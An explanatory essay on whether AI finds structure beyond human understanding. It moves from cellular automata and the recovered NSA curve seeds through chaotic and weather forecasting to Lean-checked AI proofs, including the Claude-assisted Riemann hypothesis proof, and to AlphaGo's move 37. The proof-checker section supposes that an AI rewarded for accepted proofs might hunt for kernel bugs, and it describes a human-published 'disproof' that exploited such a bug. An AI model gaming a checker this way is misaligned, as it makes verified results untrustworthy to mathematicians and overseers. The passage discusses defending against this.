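The failure on Rule 30 was a limit of those models as they were trained. Running the rule for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 lookups in an eight-entry table, which a person could do by hand in under an hour. So data that is orderly to a person who knows the rule can be noise to a neural network that must answer directly.

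In another experiment, some of the starting cells were hidden from the models. The computing needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the models were trying every possibility and eliminating the wrong ones.

Epiplexity also gives xenocomplexity a more exact meaning. Data might have little structure for observers with a person's computing power and a great deal for a more powerful observer. But epiplexity measures what a program can use for prediction, so it doesn't show whether a person could learn the structure from a good explanation. If secure cryptography is possible, high-epiplexity data provably exist, but the proof guarantees only an amount of epiplexity that grows with the logarithm of the data's length. That is very little, although Finzi and colleagues measure much more in some real data.

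More computing power can also reduce an observer's need for structure. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid, an observer with limited time benefits from learning which shapes emerge and how they collide, while one with unlimited time can just run the rule. So a stronger mind would not necessarily need stranger concepts than ours, and for some purposes it might need fewer.

### Where the NSA's numbers came from

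Some numbers used in American cryptography show how a simple rule can lie behind apparent disorder. Many secure internet connections rely on elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated using remainders after division by a large prime. In 2000 the United States adopted a set of standard curves. The value of b in each came from a "seed" of 160 binary digits, scrambled by a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had tried huge numbers of seeds to find a curve it could secretly break.

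The best available account of where the seeds came from was that of Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, as reported in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). He thought they came from scrambling a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Nobody could find the phrase, and Solinas died in 2023.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the real origin. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that it took less than half an hour. Claude supposed that the NSA's programmer had used an ordinary 1990s pseudorandom generator, and wrote a program to test 34 combinations. In several seeds, the top digits of each 32-digit block were always zero. This would happen by chance about once in 5,810 cases, and is typical of a generator in the C programming language's standard library.

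That generator works like the small one above, but multiplies by 25,214,903,917, adds 11 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2⁴⁸. The seeds of the best-known curves preserved only a small part of each number it produced. Claude therefore used lattice reduction, a method that can recover unknown whole numbers from many pieces of partial information, and then ran the generator backwards to its starting value. The starting values were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

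The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, is the 1,842nd candidate from a run that began on 16 August 1997. The generator's code and two numbers, the time and the candidate's position, are enough to reproduce it. News.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports that the method recovers all 160 digits of each seed exactly. The probability of such a match occurring by chance is far below one in 10³⁰. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, confirmed it with a separate program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

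The discovery also makes a backdoor much less plausible. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Even if the NSA could have picked any of them as the starting time, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after that, it would have had only about a billion (10⁹) seeds to choose from. The best-known proposal for hiding a weakness in this way needed about 10²¹ seeds.

Some of the disorder remains. Valsorda lists 21 seeds from these runs that passed the known tests, but the standards used only ten of them. For P-256, the 876th candidate had already passed, and nobody knows why the NSA went on to the 1,842nd. A bug in a 1997 program is one possibility.

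The seeds were never xenocomplex, although they had looked random to people for more than 25 years. The rule takes a few lines to state, and any programmer can follow it. The searchers missed it because they trusted a false memory and looked in the wrong place. Claude was also helped by the generator being weak. If the NSA had used a secure one with a truly random starting value of 256 digits, even a much more capable AI would probably have found nothing.

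### Machines that forecast chaos

Neural networks can learn to forecast chaotic systems without being given the equations. In a well-known 2018 demonstration, Jaideep Pathak and colleagues at the University of Maryland generated a long record of chaotic motion from the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes the flickering of a flame front. They then trained a network to continue the record. Most of the network's connections were random and stayed fixed, and the researchers adjusted only the final layer, using a simple statistical fit.

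The network's forecasts stayed close to the true motion for about eight Lyapunov times. Errors grow by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, over that period, so the network must have learned the rule very accurately. This supports the view that disorder can hide a learnable rule. It doesn't show that the network can forecast past the limit set by the horizon formula, because the data came from a simulation with almost no measurement error, which made δ₀ very small. With noisy measurements of a real flame, the same network's forecasts would have failed sooner.

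Pathak's network had to train on the system it would forecast, but more recent models train on many other systems beforehand. Yuanzhao Zhang and William Gilpin tested general-purpose forecasting models on 135 chaotic systems they had not been trained on. When data were scarce, the models did about as well as networks trained specially for each system. Even after their exact forecasts failed, they often still reproduced the overall shape and statistics of the motion.

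In 2025 Gilpin, Jeffrey Lai and Anthony Bao trained a model called Panda on about 20,000 simulated chaotic systems, which they made by repeatedly altering and combining known ones. Panda could then forecast unfamiliar systems, including some measured in real experiments, from a short stretch of data.

Another study by Zhang and Gilpin in 2025 gives a reason to doubt that the models had discovered general laws of chaos that people lack. They found that general-purpose forecasting models often worked by "context parroting", or finding an earlier stretch of the data that resembles the latest one and copying what came next. A very simple program that did only this scored better than the leading general-purpose models, with a tiny fraction of the computation. The method works because a chaotic system often returns close to a state it has been in before, and it stops working once the small difference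 between the two states has grown.

The statistics of chaotic motion often remain predictable after the details are lost. In the doubling example, nobody can say where an imprecisely known number will be after a hundred steps, but over a long run almost every starting number spends half its time below 0.5. AI Impacts warns that statistical prediction is not always possible. Some systems can settle into several different patterns of behaviour, and in others the statistics drift unpredictably. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed, but it could not use them to recover the lost details.

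### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long thought that useful forecasts of day-to-day weather can reach about two weeks ahead. Beyond that, a forecast is no more accurate than the historical average for the date. AI Impacts puts the current limit at about ten days.

The atmosphere may have a stricter limit than the horizon formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small errors in small whirls of air grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Suppose an error takes three days to spread from features 500 km across to features 1,000 km across, and that each halving of the size shortens the time by a factor of 0.63, which is a standard estimate for turbulence. The total time for an error to grow from the tiniest scale is then

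3 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) ≈ 8 days.

The sum stays finite however small the first error is. Better measurement therefore eventually adds almost nothing to how far ahead we can predict, whereas in the doubling example each extra digit always adds another step.

Tobias Selz, Michael Riemer and George Craig estimated in 2022 how far forecasters are from that point. They ran a physical model of the atmosphere on 12 real cases, reducing the uncertainty in the starting conditions in stages, from today's level to a thousandth of it. Perfecting the starting conditions would extend forecasts by four or five days, and a 90% reduction gave nearly all of that gain. Beyond that, rapid error growth in storm clouds limited further improvement. The estimate assumes the model represents the atmosphere well, but it suggests that today's forecast horizon depends partly on our instruments and that the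 atmosphere imposes a limit not far beyond it.

AI weather models can beat the best physical models on many measures, so better modelling also extends how far ahead people can forecast. But these models are poor evidence about the ultimate limit of forecasting. In 2023 Selz and Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, reproduced the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of very small errors. The model behaved much like a physical one when two starting states differed by about as much as today's measurement errors, but it completely failed to reproduce the fast early growth when the difference was very small. If the model were right, people could forecast the weather as far ahead as they liked by measuring well enough.

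A likely reason is that Pangu-Weather learned from weather maps with points about 25 km apart, too coarse to show individual storm clouds. If a model leaves out the process that makes small errors grow, its forecasts can't show how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable.

This matters for the most striking challenge to the two-week limit. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. For two forecasts a day throughout 2020, they compared GraphCast's output with the actual weather and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The adjusted forecasts averaged 86% less error at ten days and remained better than the historical average for more than 30 days.

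Nobody could have issued these forecasts in 2020, because the adjustments used the weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict. The doubling example shows how much this helps. Someone who knows ten digits of the starting number can forecast ten steps. If they watch the next 30 steps and note whether each result is above or below 0.5, they learn 30 digits of the starting number. They can then "forecast" those 30 steps perfectly, but they still know nothing about the steps after that.

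The adjusted states may also have compensated for GraphCast's mistakes rather than described the real atmosphere more accurately. A starting state has more than 200 million numbers to adjust, which leaves plenty of room for this. Vonich and Hakim checked by giving the same states to Pangu-Weather. If the states were closer to the truth, they should have helped both models about equally. Pangu-Weather's forecast error fell by at most 21%, with the largest benefit at four days. Vonich and Hakim concluded that the adjustments partly corrected errors in the recorded weather and partly made up for flaws in GraphCast.

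Their earlier study of the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest was more encouraging on this point. Adjusted states from GraphCast improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts by a similar amount, and the benefit lasted about 23 days. But the study covered only one event, and the adjustments again depended on knowing the outcome.

In a fair test, researchers would publish a forecast made only from the observations available at the time, then wait to compare it with the actual weather. If an AI system repeatedly predicted day-to-day weather a month ahead better than the historical average does, that would show that the two-week limit came from our instruments and models.

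## Mathematics: proofs checked before they were understood

A computer can check a mathematical proof straight away, even if nobody understands it, whereas forecasters have to wait to find out whether they were right. Mathematics therefore gives the clearest evidence on whether AI's answers stay beyond human understanding.

Mathematicians faced this problem long before AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. It cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours had not used. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 more complicated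 arrangements and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer took about 1,200 hours to show that the map could not contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could survey the proof of the four colour theorem, meaning read it through and see that every step follows. He argued that accepting it meant trusting an experiment with a machine, which was new in mathematics. Part of his objection weakened in 2005, when Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner checked the whole proof, including the computer's part, with a program much more reliable than a human reader. But their check doesn't explain why four colours are enough. The usual explanation is still that hundreds of separate cases all turn out to work.

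Referees had similar trouble with a 1998 proof in which Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson used long computer calculations to show that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and then said they were 99% certain it was correct. To settle the matter, Hales organised a computer check of every step and finished it in 2014.

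### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. The checker most AI systems now use is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in the early 2010s. A large part of Lean, the elaborator, translates what a person or an AI writes into a very basic language. A small part, the kernel, then checks the translation step by step.

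For example, Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and an operation S that adds one, so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is then

2 + S(S(0)) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.

Each step applies one of the rules or a definition, and a program can confirm this just by comparing symbols. For longer arguments, Lean treats a proof of "if A, then B" as a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Given a proof of A, the kernel checks that the procedure applies to it and accepts B. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so a simple program can check a proof produced by a very complicated one.

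Every proof starts from assumptions. Lean has three standard axioms, which most mathematicians accept. One lets Lean treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another does the same for objects that are equivalent in some chosen sense, as ½ and 2/4 are. The third, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick a member of any non-empty collection, even without a rule for picking it. A careless or dishonest author could add another axiom, such as the theorem they were supposed to prove, so Lean can list every axiom a proof uses.

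The kernel may also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. According to skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof was invalid because it exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled one kind of definition, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report.

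Programmers have written several independent kernels, and two of them rarely make the same mistake. Checking a proof with more than one therefore protects well against accidental errors, but less well against a proof designed to fool every checker. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), the checker nanoda did not have the July bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda. An AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might learn to look for such bugs. The best protection so far is a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

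People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone left out "positive", 0³ + 5³ = 5³ would be a solution, and Lean would correctly accept it as a disproof of the misstated theorem.

Reading a statement is much less work than reading a proof. A package in Lean's public index proves Sendov's conjecture, which concerns polynomials, and a reader needs to inspect only 87 lines of it. The proof follows an explanation published by Terence Tao, titled "A digestion".

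Even when a formal statement is correct, the accompanying paper may not be. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a paper and a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models found two different proofs. A mathematician studying the paper might therefore have spent weeks trying to understand an argument that Lean had never checked.

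### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. For a million it gives about 78,628, while the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, then for any x above about 2,700 the error is less than

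√x ln x / 8π,

which is about 550 when x is a million.

Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians can extend to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Each of those other zeros adds an error to the estimate of the number of primes up to x, and this error grows roughly like x to the power β, where β is the zero's real part. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros have a real part of exactly ½, which would make the error grow as slowly as possible.

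On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof in Lean instead of as a paper. It had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

The work had taken about six weeks. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge describing the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who had dealt with an easier relative of the problem. Stepanov's method depends on the fact that a polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, even counting repeated zeros more than once. For example, (x − 3)² has degree 2 and a single zero that counts twice. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero that counts 50 times at every point of some set, the set contains at most 20 points.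 Stepanov could therefore put an upper limit on the size of a set by constructing a suitable polynomial.

One can test whether a zero of a polynomial counts twice by differentiating the polynomial and checking whether the result is also zero there. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this test, because nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had an idea for a substitute that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude towards the full problem. Claude then proposed a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Counting the primes up to X takes a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million.

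Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him admitting that he was publishing the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) says his knowledge was limited in areas such as higher-rank automorphic forms, the more complicated kinds of symmetrical function. The mathematician Daniel Litt said that the proof was extremely likely to be correct but that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

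The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had coincidentally published four questions to ask about any such proof: Is the formal statement right? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

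The statement was already in Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in a journal the year before, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In ordinary notation, the statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one. Excluding that point does not make the hypothesis any easier to prove.

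Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Diario TI's *Un matemático de Anthropic y Claude prueban la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the Mathlib statement. The communities also ran several checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. That largely deals with the weakness Kumar exposed in July.

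Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) coordinated much of the checking. The proof had taken weeks to find, but the checker con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and another checker, nanoda, did so in about 28 minutes. The proof used only the three standard axioms. Sutherland put the chance of an error at roughly zero. His checks also covered a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.

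*The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes a widely shared claim, made on the day of the announcement, that the proof had a fatal flaw. Experts found nothing to support it. Refuting a proof that has passed these tests requires finding an unusual axiom, a mistake in the statement or a bug common to all the checkers. Strange-looking code is not enough, and 17 million lines are bound to contain plenty of it.

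### From 17 million lines to 15 steps

The length of the first version was a poor measure of the proof's difficulty. Alpöge had written that a readable account would take more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers around the world repeated the figure. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he explains that the figure was a joke and that he finds very large numbers funny. He also conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously" and expected much of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

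On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released two much shorter versions of the proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* puts the compact version at 76,000 lines and the more readable one at about 300,000. HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis* gives 113,000 and 477,000 because it includes comments and blank lines. Independent computer checks confirmed the shortened proof too.

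| Version | Lines | Time to read at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17.4 million | 16.5 years |
| Readable, 25 November | about 300,000 | 104 days |
| Compact, 25 November | 76,000 | 26 days |

The readable version of the proof is four times as long as the compact one. Removing explanations or combining simple steps into complicated ones makes a proof shorter but harder to follow. Description length has the same drawback, since the shortest program that produces something is often hard to understand.

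Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* states that shortening a proof requires understanding it. That is usually true on paper but not in Lean, where anyone can delete a passage and rerun the checker to see whether the proof still works. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze had doubts about a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, and asked Lean's users to check it. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. So although Claude and its users shortened the Riemann proof quickly, that does not show that anybody had understood it by 25 November.

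An explanation by Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is better evidence of understanding, because it sets out the main argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and one of its central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. In the simplest case, any whole number divisible by a million is either 0 or at least a million in size, so a number that is divisible by a million but smaller than a million in size must be 0. The Riemann proof constructs far more elaborate objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large, and gets the exponent ½ from this conflict. This is an old strategy in number theory that any mathematician would recognise.

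Others have written out the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language. One project published an account of 1,687 pages, and Bartosz Naskręcki published one of 1,155. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, had predicted in HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* that mathematicians working together could get the proof below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000. Naskręcki's account came close to 1,000 pages within about ten days. However, AI wrote much of both accounts, and people still have to learn the proof from them.

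On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended the method to a wider class of zeta functions. Its Lean proof takes three published theorems as additional axioms. Using a method in new cases is one of the best signs of understanding, but when AI helps find the extension, it is hard to tell how much of that understanding is human.

### Other proofs from the same autumn

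In October OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It states that no zero of the zeta function has a real part greater than some fixed number below 1. Mathematicians had known for more than a century that the real parts are all less than 1, but they could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The paper ran to 49 pages. Superinteressante reports that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page. A proof that short can rely on a great deal that specialists already know, but one of them can hold the whole argument in mind.

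AI proofs can also be short from the start. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. Rotating a globe leaves its axis in place. The problem was whether every reasonable transformation of a space with infinitely many dimensions must also leave some smaller part of the space in place. The paper constructs a transformation that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed the proof checkers. The problem had been open for decades, but the difficulty evidently lay in finding the construction, since the finished proof is so short.

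The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs. In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with a system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The system found the proof on its third day. The proof passed a check in Lean, a proof-checking program, and Scott Aaronson reported that experts had gone through it and understood it.

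Together with the 3SUM result, which other researchers soon rewrote in about five pages, these cases suggest that AI often finds proofs that people missed but can follow. However, they are not a random sample, because experts have good reason to study solutions to famous problems and may never examine most of the hundreds of lesser results that OpenAI released on a single day in October.

### Publishing a proof before understanding it

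Some mathematicians thought Alpöge should have waited. In a press report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Conrad had once supervised Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on a different proof without AI for almost 12 years and released an unfinished draft of about 900 pages on the same day. People with no connection to Masullo also criticized the release. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal, who called the release "garbled" and thought an intelligible account should have come first.

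Alpöge answered that he had not wanted to attach a sloppy AI-written paper to such an important problem, and that he could not have written a readable one himself. Releasing the code also let outsiders confirm the result within a day. But his colleagues produced a version for human readers only five days later, so a short delay would have addressed much of the criticism.

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, takes a different approach in a guest post on Tao's blog. The post is about OpenAI's October release, not the Riemann proof, so it isn't a reply to Conrad. News.at's *Mathematik und KI* summarises the post. The release contained 721 manuscripts, and Lean had checked about 42% of the main results. Calegari complains that the papers are badly written and don't credit earlier work properly, and that some are wrong. He still wants mathematicians to make the results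 their own. He thinks authors should have to explain why a result is interesting, journals should give more weight to ideas and exposition, and students should learn to explain mathematics better.

Conrad expects authors to understand a proof before they publish it, while Calegari is mainly concerned with how the profession can come to understand it afterwards. Conrad's rule would clearly help when no proof checker is involved, because a reader who cannot follow the manuscript cannot tell whether the argument is too difficult or wrong, and an author who understood it could say which. OpenAI withdrew three of its papers the day after releasing them. The case for waiting is weaker when Lean has checked a proof, because the reader at least knows that there is a valid argument to understand.

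Knowing that a theorem is true can be useful even if nobody understands its proof. Mathematicians had written hundreds of papers that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions are now theorems. For example, one method tests whether a number n is prime by repeating a short calculation for every whole number from 2 up to 2(ln n)², or about 106,000 calculations for a 100-digit number. Mathematicians had shown that this method always gives the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, so they can now rely on it.

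Tao thinks Alpöge and Claude's work is missing the most valuable part. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work, which he compares to strip-mining a landscape. He calls the knowledge that surrounds a proof, such as which approaches fail and why, the "penumbra". Human authors pick this up during months of work, and much of it reaches other people through their papers and lectures. A file of Lean code contains hardly any of it. Tao added that in this case people could at least question a human author, and Anthropic could supply more of the penumbra by publishing Claude's failed attempts.

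In his 2008 essay "Understanding Proofs", the philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad offers a more practical way to judge what people have learned. He treats understanding as a set of abilities, such as filling in a proof's missing details, picking out its main idea, relating it to other proofs, saying where it uses each assumption and adapting it to new problems. By the start of December, people could do some of this with the Riemann proof. Rubinstein had identified its main ideas, and Alpöge had traced it back to Stepanov. Tao's remark fairly described the first few days, but it was already becoming less accurate. The harder test will be whether number theorists can use the method on unsolved problems and explain how they did it without consulting Claude.

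### Temporary and permanent incomprehension

None of the 2026 proofs is an argument that people seriously tried to understand and could not. They also show that a proof nobody understands a day after it appears may still be understood later. But they are limited evidence against xenocomplexity, because people had posed all these problems in human concepts and Claude had learned its mathematics from human writing. Alpöge's proof also builds directly on Mathlib, a library that people wrote. An AI that developed its own mathematics from scratch might use ideas that are much harder to translate.

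There are also theorems whose proofs must be extremely long. Suppose a formula could take the length of any theorem and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A program could then check whether a statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement. So no such formula exists, and however generous a limit we choose, some fairly short theorems have no proof within it. Stronger axioms can make some of these proofs much shorter, as Kurt Gödel pointed out, but the same argument applies to those axioms.

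The argument doesn't show that any theorem people care about is of this kind, though the four-colour theorem may be. In 1997 mathematicians reduced its list of arrangements to 633, but by 2025 nobody had found a proof short enough to check by hand. In a more extreme case from 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied ways of colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof of impossibility took up about 200 terabytes, and nobody can say why the limit falls where it does.

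Neither theorem is clearly xenocomplex. People understand how both proofs work, but they lack a reason that covers all the cases at once. There may be no such reason for any mind to find, as may be true of the longest chess endings.

People might also fail to understand a proof because too few of them try. Calegari mentions the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that runs to more than 10,000 pages. Mathematicians announced it in the 1980s and completed it about two decades later, by which time many others had lost interest in the subject. If AI solves problems faster than people want to study the solutions, there could be a large part of mathematics that nobody understands, even though people would be able to.

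For a proof to be a convincing case of xenocomplexity, and not just long or neglected, an AI would have to use the proof's ideas repeatedly to solve new problems, while experts who had studied them for years still could not. This repeated use would show that the ideas were more than a list of cases.

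## Science and games: results that came without an explanation

A proof checker can confirm a mathematical argument that nobody understands, but it can't check a machine's move in a game or its claim about a protein. People test those by seeing whether the move wins, or whether the claim matches measurements or holds up in experiments. These tests can show that an answer works without showing why, and people have found the reason in only some cases.

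### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board wins. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. This let Lee take the space between that stone and the edge, which teachers had long said was too much to give away. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that the move completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge only a machine had.

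One of AlphaGo's networks, trained on human games, gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. That figure measures how unusual the move was, not how hard it is to understand. Two games later, Lee won with a move that AlphaGo had rated just as improbable.

AlphaGo won the second game after 211 moves, but the win is only weak evidence that any one of them was good. Professionals later explained that the stone worked together with AlphaGo's stones elsewhere, and that influence over the centre was worth more than the space at the edge. Reasons for a move are easy to think of once it has worked, though. Professionals also began to play similar moves themselves, which is stronger evidence. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a later Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had hardly changed for decades,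 then rose after programs became better than people. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves were better than earlier novelties. Players had probably memorised some of the new moves from programs, but Go games soon reach positions nobody has seen before, where memory is not enough.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested directly whether people could learn ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead. For each position, one late layer of the network produces 16,384 numbers. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers that was stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along the lines it rejected. In symbols, they looked for a list of weights v that would

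minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

Here z⁺ stands for the layer's numbers on the chosen line and z⁻ for its numbers on a rejected one. The expression ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero.

Suppose the layer produced only three numbers. Two chosen lines give (3, 1, 2) and (4, 0, 5), and their rejected alternatives give (1, 1, 4) and (2, 3, 3). Only the first number is higher on the chosen line in both comparisons, so the weights (1, 0, 0) would be a candidate for what AlphaZero's choices increase. If a plan involves avoiding something, the weighted total would be lower on the chosen line.

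Most candidates found this way are familiar ideas or apply to a single position, so the researchers filtered them. They started with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version that rarely chose the right moves, training it on some example positions and testing it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Finally, they kept only those that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. Fewer than 1.8% of the candidates passed both filters.

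Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

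| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the enemy king, which later let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Players have long used bishops to provoke pawn moves, but they rarely give up a queen for such a slow advantage. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before being taught it, and two of four new ones afterwards.

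The grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but in a later one rejected the correct pawn advance because it let the opponent keep an extra pawn.

The four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the teaching had no effect and the two sets were equally hard, a rise that large would happen by chance about one time in 50. However, much of the rise came from the first grandmaster. The other three went from 13 out of 40 to 19, a rise that would happen by chance about one time in eight. The second set may also have been easier, and no comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles, although Schut and colleagues did make such a comparison for the student network, which learned a concept much faster from examples of it than from random positions.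 The evidence that people learned the concepts therefore comes partly from the players' comments, which show that they followed AlphaZero's plans and often found them new.

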